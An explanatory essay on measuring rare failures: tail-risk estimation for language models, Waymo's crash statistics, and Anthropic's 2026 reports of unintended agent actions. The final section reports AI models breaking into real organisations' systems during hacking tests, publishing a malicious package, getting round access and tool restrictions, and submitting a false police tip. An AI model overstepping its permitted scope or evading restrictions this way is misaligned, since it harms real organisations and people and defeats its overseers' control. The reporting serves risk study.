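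Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could also test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested, and p often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful rewording. The first figure is too small to check by plain sampling, but the gap would still be large if the true value were much higher. A precise measurement of p for one wording may therefore tell a tester little about the risk when the next person asks for the same thing in different words.

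Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst p among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so different wordings of the same request usually appeared in both groups. Forecasting for requests on new subjects would be harder.

### The average of the worst 5%

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) summarises the tail in a single number. It is the average loss within the worst stated share of cases. For the worst 5%,

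CVaR = E[L | L ≥ v],

where L is the loss, E stands for the average, and v is the loss that only the worst 5% of cases reach. Suppose that three chatbots each give 100 answers, and that someone works out how much damage each answer does.

| Chatbot | Damage per answer | Mean | CVaR (worst 5%) | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 for 50 answers, $3 for 50 | $2 | $3 | $3 |
| B | $1 for 95 answers, $21 for 5 | $2 | $21 | $21 |
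| C | $1 for 99 answers, $101 for 1 | $2 | $21 | $101 |

The mean is the same for all three chatbots, but the CVaR is seven times as high for B as for A. CVaR is still an average, so it does not distinguish B from C, whose one very bad answer does nearly five times as much damage as any of B's. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses a more general measure, called a spectral risk measure, for AI agents that work in several steps. Its weights can keep rising with severity, so C's worst answer could count for more.

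*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to eleven models, using 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three AI judges scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers turned these into four harm scores between 0 and 1, then summed −log(1 − h) over the four scores h to get the answer's total risk. Some of the models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were already old when the study came out in January 2026, and all eleven are old now. The table shows six of them.

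| Model | Mean risk | CVaR (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

The results published by Abhishek and colleagues don't support their conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Among the eleven models, whenever one model's CVaR was at least twice another's, their means differed by a factor of at least 2.8. Ranking the models by CVaR also gives the same order as ranking them by mean, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places. CVaR can reveal a difference that the mean hides, as with chatbots A and B, but in this study it added very little to what the mean already showed.

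Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest. The judges did not know which model had written an answer, and the ranking stayed stable when the researchers changed the set of judges, so the overlap may not have mattered much. A more basic limitation is that the worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45 prompts, which would probably not include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

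### Estimates from outside a model

Angell and colleagues needed access to the models' internals, which most outsiders do not have for commercial models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed only to send prompts and read the replies. They first fixed a distribution that gives every possible prompt a definite probability. To draw a prompt from it, a computer generates random numbers and converts them into a string of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small separate model, and the string need not make sense.

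They then approach the rare event in stages. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, they wanted the probability of a reply at least 6,000 tokens long. The longest tenth of the replies to 1,000 random prompts had at least 492 tokens. Starting from the prompts that had produced those, they generated similar prompts, keeping only ones that also drew at least 492 tokens. The longest tenth of the new replies had at least 1,022 tokens, and another round raised the threshold to 2,243. In the last set, about 23% of the replies reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was

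0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 ≈ 0.00023.

This took 3,700 replies. With the same number, plain sampling would on average have found less than one case. For GPT-5.4, at a different reasoning setting and with a threshold of 20,000 tokens, the estimate was 1.3%.

The method estimates the probability of failure under the stated distribution, without a guaranteed margin of error. In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval, but Eshra and colleagues do not claim to have validated the method for much rarer events. They also tested only over-long and repetitive replies, which waste computing power and are easy to measure. The method needs a score that rises as a failure gets closer, and it may be much harder to score how close an agent is to doing something dangerous.

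The estimates also depended on the choice of prompts, some changing by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of an over-long reply was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as estimates of how often failures occur in real use. The results can still help a developer compare two models on the same prompts.

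### Sound bounds for a single prompt

Someone deciding whether to release a model may find an upper bound on the chance of failure more useful than an estimate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of bound on the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

The first comes from a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval. A tester samples n answers, counts the harmful ones and calculates a lower and an upper bound. If testers calculate 95% intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals will contain the true probability. With no harmful answers, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is about 3.7/n, slightly above the 3/n of the one-sided rule because the interval also allows for errors in the other direction. The guarantee requires independent samples but no assumption about the shape of the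 tail. The drawback, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes, is that demonstrating a very small probability of failure by testing takes a very large number of trials.

Nazeri and colleagues' own method gives a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer that is certain, not just 95% reliable. A model builds its answer one token at a time, so its possible answers form a tree, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the exact probability of that answer. A search program follows branches that look likely to become harmful. If it finds two separate harmful branches with probabilities of 1 and 2 in 100,000, the chance of a harmful answer must be at least 3 in 100,000. A poor search gives a lower, less useful bound, but the bound is still correct, and further searching cannot reduce it.

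In one experiment with a small Llama model, the standard interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to 5.2%. With the same small budget, the tree search proved that harmful answers were possible, with a probability of at least about 4 in 10 million. Together, these results leave a range of five orders of magnitude. The search cannot provide an upper bound, because the branches it has not explored may also lead to harmful answers.

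Both guarantees are about what a classifier labels as harmful. In several of the experiments, the classifier only looked for certain words, which might also appear in a harmless answer. The bound on the probability of those words is correct, but someone still has to decide whether producing them counts as harm. A bound for one prompt also does not apply to a reworded version, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording can change the probability enormously.

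### The judge's mistakes

Sampling more answers does not correct a judge's errors, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains why. Suppose 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000. In 100,000 answers, it will flag on average about 10 harmless ones and 0.9 harmful ones. The measured rate is therefore about 11 times the true one, and making the judge better at catching harmful answers would hardly help.

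If f is the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags and r is the share of harmful ones that it catches, a standard correction is

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating f and r by comparing the judge's decisions with human ones. This takes a lot of human work when the behaviour is rare. In the example above, people who checked 10,000 harmless answers would expect to find one false alarm, and would have a 37% chance of finding none. If they overestimated f as 12 in 100,000, the corrected rate would be negative.

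Comparing models does not always avoid the problem, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying the same correction to both models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence.

With importance sampling, a single misjudged answer can greatly distort the estimate. In the earlier example, each harmful answer had a weight of 0.0002. The altered model gave ordinary answers about half as often as the original did, so each ordinary answer would have a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flagged one ordinary answer among the 500 as harmful, the estimate would rise from 0.01% to about 0.41%. A person should therefore check any flagged answer with an unusually large weight.

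### Attackers who choose their inputs

A probability calculated from random inputs helps predict accidents, but attackers do not choose inputs at random. Suppose that one possible request in a billion works half the time and the others never work. Someone sending random requests would succeed once in two billion attempts on average, while an attacker who found the working request could repeat it and succeed half the time. The average over all requests does not show how hard the working request is to find.

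Attackers can also repeat a request. A request with a p of 0.1% looks safe in a single test, but 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Developers can make this harder by limiting or monitoring repeated attempts, and estimates of p help them decide where to set the limit.

Searching for failures is a more direct test of what attackers can do, and forecasts can help testers plan the search. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, a tester with a fixed budget had to choose between many requests written by a cheap model and fewer written by a better one. Choosing by forecast gave the more productive option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

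## Waymo's cars and the human crash rate

Testers have to extrapolate when a system has had too little real-world use for them to count its failures. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, no longer has this problem with ordinary injuries. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's calculation that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. A week before that article appeared, California barred the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

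### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires four numbers, the crashes and miles of each, and these are hard to choose fairly. Waymo takes the human crashes from police records and the human miles from state traffic estimates, both for the areas where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and leaves out freeways because its own cars have driven few miles on them. Within those limits, the benchmark includes all drivers, drunk or sober. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) also sorts the crashes into 11 types, such as collisions at intersections and collisions with cyclists.

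Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If Waymo drives half its miles in each, its benchmark is 4, even if people do most of their driving in the suburbs. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the missing adjustment could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on when the taxis drive most.

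The comparison also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and then hits someone else's car has crashed at the same rate as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

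The largest correction is for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Dividing the human count by 0.68 to account for the unreported crashes raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

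### The results through June 2026

The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals in the last column account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts, but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
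| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance cannot explain reductions this large. An error in correcting for unreported crashes also could not have produced the reductions in airbag deployments and serious injuries, because those figures include no such correction.

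The cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes compared with 404 in the benchmark. Their advantage is much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169, and these make up nearly half of all their injury crashes. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so its crash rate partly depends on how well the people around its cars drive. A car waiting at a red light, for example, can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and finds that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

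The reduction also varies by city, mainly because the human benchmark does. Waymo's rates were similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, but the human benchmarks were 6.71 and 1.95. The reduction was therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. The overall reduction of 82% would be lower if Waymo had driven more of its miles in cities where people crash less.

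### Outside checks and criticisms

The most useful outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers. Its researchers discarded about a quarter of the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, including duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes. They then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as the company's own figure.

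The two studies agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found a police-reportable crash rate only 35% below the human one in San Francisco, where Waymo finds its largest reduction in injuries. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% above the human one, though the sample was small. The studies measured different crashes over different periods, which may explain the disagreement. Waymo also accepts that under-reporting may vary by place, in which case a single national correction could be wrong for San Francisco.

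Even this check relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), no other major operator of driverless taxis publishes its mileage. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former competitor, but could not calculate a crash rate. Waymo's results therefore give little reason to trust another company's cars.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the average may not describe the system on the road today. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing them by software version would leave too few miles in each group. The injury reduction has at least been stable. The insurance paper *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites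 a reduction of 80% over the first 7.1 million miles.

But a total this large can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version doubled the injury rate for 5 million miles, about ten days of driving at the pace of early 2026. It would cause three or four extra injury crashes, and the overall reduction would still be 82%.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police records omit untouched vehicles too, so the exclusion applies to both sides. It would still favour Waymo if driverless cars cause crashes between other road users more often than human drivers do, for example by stopping unexpectedly.

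### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Deaths are too rare for a comparison of this kind. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and must have passed 275 million soon afterwards.

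Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle, in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo and a car behind it were stopped at a red light when a human driver ran into them at high speed, killing one person. The Waymo was not at fault, but the rate of 1.09 includes every road death, whoever caused it, so leaving out only the deaths Waymo didn't cause would bias the comparison.

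Each death raises the number of miles required.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths. It had three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless there were others among the crashes for which it has not obtained a police report. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the best estimate of the rate is 0.37 per 100 million miles, about a third of the human rate, but the 95% upper bound is 1.75, 60% above the human rate. The comparison is also rough because the human rate includes freeways and country roads, and because it counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, not just one company's. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about fatalities.

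The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since the same kinds of crash cause both. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. But these were all crashes that human drivers had been in, so they could not include a kind of fatal mistake that only a driverless car would make.

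### The freeway ban and the recalls

The kinds of mistake that worry regulators have mostly not led to injuries. Waymo has issued at least five recalls since late 2025. A software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which is usually fixed with an update, without taking the cars to a garage.

| Recall | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | Waymo had finished a software fix in November |
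| May 2026 | Driving in floods | Recall of thousands of cars |
| June 2026 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | Recall of nearly 3,900 cars |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | Waymo stopped freeway rides; no other fix by 30 November |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | Waymo had finished a software fix on 6 November |

The freeway trouble began in the spring, when cars drove past signs closing the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made changes and began restoring the rides in late July. The problem then returned, and the company's recall documents list 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

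California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November, citing concern about "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In one of the cases that led to the ban, three Waymos entered the same construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another, a Waymo tried to get past patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. After the ban, Waymo stopped all its driverless freeway rides, which it had been offering in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By 30 November both new recalls appeared to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, which were still running on city streets.

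None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, so even a comparison that included freeways would have recorded no harm from them. The regulator acted because a car could injure a road crew. That is a good reason to act before anyone is hurt, but 11 incidents are not enough to conclude that Waymo is worse at this than people are. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and a fair comparison would require knowing how often they do so and how many freeway miles they and Waymo each drove. The stronger evidence against Waymo is that its cars kept entering closed lanes after it had tried to fix the problem.

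The school-bus problem followed a similar course. Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after that date. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the fix had worked. The agency has not reached a finding, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

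Some harms don't appear in a crash rate. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes a July letter in which the head of NHTSA told the industry that driverless cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters. A patient could die because of such a delay without a crash occurring.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, so one may misread a closure sign that the next reads correctly. If one Waymo misreads the sign, others with the same software are likely to misread it in the same way, as the three cars near Burlingame apparently did. Engineers call this correlated failure, meaning that failures tend to occur together because they share a cause.

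Suppose two fleets both average one crash a day. In the first, crashes happen independently. In the second, the cars share a fault that an unusual condition triggers on one day in 100, and there are fewer crashes than in the first fleet on all other days.

| | Separate errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes on an ordinary day | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected crashes on the one day in 100 | 1 | 50.5 |
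| Mean per day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation per day | 1 | 5.1 |
| Chance of 20 or more crashes on any one day | Almost zero | About 1% |

The means are equal because 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 50.5 = 1. Each fleet should have about 365 crashes a year, but the standard deviation of that total is 19 for the first and 97 for the second. A hospital that could easily cope with one crash a day could be overwhelmed by 50.

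The second fleet has a 74% chance of getting through a 30-day trial without triggering its hidden fault. It would then have about 15 crashes, while the first fleet would have about 30. A city that chose between them after such a trial would probably choose the second fleet and believe that it was twice as safe.

Very little correlation is enough to produce this effect. If N cars each have a probability p of crashing on a given day, and any two cars' crashes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the daily total is

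Np(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 4,488 cars, the second fleet's ρ is only about 0.0055. That correlation is too small to notice by comparing two cars, but it multiplies the variance by about 26, and the effect grows with fleet size. Waymo's confidence intervals rest on the assumption that crashes occur independently, so they would be too narrow if its injury crashes came in clusters. Waymo publishes the date of each crash, so a researcher could check for clustering.

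Human errors are not fully independent either, since fog or a holiday weekend can affect thousands of drivers at once. Shared software also has a large advantage over human drivers, because one good update corrects every car. Waymo could also take its whole fleet off the freeways as soon as it decided to. A company can reduce the remaining risk by installing each update on a few cars first, but this will not reveal a fault that only a rare condition triggers.

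### The average driver or a careful one?

The best argument for accepting "safer than the average driver" as a standard is that the average driver would otherwise be on the road. Waymo estimates that its cars have already avoided 841 injury crashes. The company also cites a RAND study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If human drivers in a region have 1,000 injury crashes a year, replacing them all with cars that are 10% safer would prevent 1,000 crashes over the decade it might take to develop something better.

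This argument holds only if the cars replace human driving. Some of Waymo's passengers might otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and its cars travel empty between rides. At 18% of the human injury rate, the service still reduces injuries if more than about 18% of its miles replace miles that average drivers would have driven. A car that was only 10% safer would need to replace human driving on more than 90% of its miles.

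Early deployment could also backfire if one terrible crash turned the public against the technology. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both companies' driverless programmes ended.

Critics object that the average is too easy to beat. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that being safer than people is better than nothing, but calls it "an unlivable standard". The average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and a few of them can raise it a lot. Suppose sober, attentive people drive 90% of all miles and have 2 injury crashes per million miles, while the other 10% of miles have 20 per million. The average is then 3.8, close to Waymo's benchmark of 3.77. A driverless car with a rate of 3 would beat the average,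 but a careful person who switched to it would be 50% more likely to be in an injury crash.

Waymo's actual rate of 0.67 would be much lower than either group's. Careful drivers would need a crash rate below 18% of the average to do better than Waymo. The objection is therefore stronger against a company that barely beats the average than against Waymo, at least for injuries on city streets.

Britain chose the stricter standard in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo uses a similar standard when it tests software before release, comparing its cars' ability to avoid collisions with that of an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. But it cannot calculate a crash rate for such a driver, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition. The nearest available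 comparison is with newer cars, which have better safety equipment, but this is only a partial substitute because their drivers may still be drunk. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

Reimer would accept human drivers as a starting point, but says the cars must be "magnitudes safer" to expand. He is right that scale matters. At the present crash rate, a fleet that drove ten times as far would have ten times as many injury crashes, and the public might judge it by that total even if human drivers would have had far more over the same distance.

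An overall crash rate also lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. A car could be worse than almost any person at stopping for school buses and still beat the average because it is very good at intersections. People expect a careful driver to handle both. California has taken this view of freeways. Sataua reports that the state will keep its restrictions until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, however few crashes they have elsewhere.

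## Anthropic's 2026 reports of unintended actions

California barred Waymo from its freeways over incidents that had injured nobody. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also changed its practice in 2026 because of a few events rather than a rise in a failure rate. Between July and October it published several reports on cases in which Claude had acted on real computer systems and websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic stopped some tests, paused some training and finally cut off all its internal evaluations from the live internet.

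### Six runs in 141,006

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents, reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations in six of those runs. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

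All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a company's application after failing to reach its intended target, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

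Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. It would have had little reason to do so if it had looked only at average harm. If someone had scored every run for harm from 0 to 10, giving each of these six a 10 and the rest 0, the mean would have been 0.0004. Someone reading a random 1% of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of finding any of the six.

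The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in another set of runs with internet access, while preparing records for METR to examine. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. According to Anthropic's September report, a first filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and no others as serious.

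### Three very different rates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had also reported an incident. It had given Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

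| Search | Runs with such actions | Records examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, September | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

Anthropic's rate of bad runs fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 between July and September, even though the number of bad runs rose by one. The rate fell because the wider search added hundreds of millions of records, not because the models had become any safer. Most of the added records showed no sign of internet access, so Claude had little or no opportunity to do this kind of harm in them.

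AISI's rate is a much better guide to what Mythos 5 does in a hacking exercise when it can reach the internet. The rate is still imprecise because it comes from only 43 runs, and its 95% interval is about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. It also covers only one model and counts any action outside the exercise's scope, while Anthropic counted unauthorised access. The ratio between the two rates therefore doesn't measure a change in safety. But someone who had seen only the rate of 1 in 69 million would have been badly unprepared for AISI's results.

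### What a single run can show

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which the model's own aims or conduct are at fault. Claude had written in its reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation, and the company largely accepted this. By September it had changed its mind. It now described two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

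Researchers gathered part of the evidence by restarting the models partway through the original runs, sometimes with altered information. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the signs that they were real were unambiguous.

The same method weakened one of the more hopeful findings from July. The internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped the attack on its own, which seemed to fit a pattern of newer models behaving better. In most of the reruns, however, it continued the attack. A recorded incident is one sample from the many ways a run could have gone, so either good or bad behaviour in it can be luck.

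Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never run a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It built one after the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Nobody would have thought to measure these rates without the incidents. The rates are informative, but they come from a simulation, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how those models would behave on a real network.

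### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder behaviour of four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction on access to data
- getting round limits on the model's own tool for fetching web pages

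Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders and filled in a form as though it might be a witness. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model claimed to remember seeing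 someone who matched a description, but left the name and contact fields blank.

The Philadelphia police knew nothing about the false homicide tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover what had happened, which accounts for most of the delay. The police department objected that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (The Business Times, 2026) adds that the disclosures prompted the Trump administration to warn AI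 companies to secure their systems.

If Haiku had carried out 100,000 such tasks and the tip had been the only failure, its success rate would have been 99.999%, the same as if the only failure had been a misspelled street name on a pizza order. The high success rate would not have been very misleading in this case, because a spam label stopped the tip and little harm was done. But a more convincing false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person without lowering the success rate any further.

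### Why Anthropic cut off the internet

Notimerica's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents. The company also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer, according to Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026).

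The suspension was reasonable even without a reliable estimate of the rate. Developers test a model because they do not yet know how it will behave, so they should not rely on its good behaviour to keep the test safe. Cutting the connection prevents this kind of harm whether the model would have caused it once in 100 runs or once in a million. It also makes testing less realistic, because developers cannot observe how the model treats real websites, and it may use thousands of them after release. If this loss of realism were much more serious, Anthropic would need a better estimate of the rate to decide whether the suspension was worth it.

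Earlier changes had been narrower. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training and temporarily reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

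### Better behaviour and greater risk

In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card, or safety document, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of part of the card, reports that Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released, but also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

The averages had improved. In coding tests where researchers supplied the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's monitoring, the model got around a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 1 in 500,000.

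The two judgements are compatible because risk depends on how often a model fails, how much damage each failure does and how much freedom people give it. The expected damage is

number of tasks × chance of a serious mistake × average damage per mistake.

A company might use an older model to draft code that a programmer checks, then replace it with a better one and trust the new model to change live databases overnight.

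| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of a serious mistake | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average damage per mistake | $500 | $50,000 |
| Expected damage a month | $5,000 | $500,000 |

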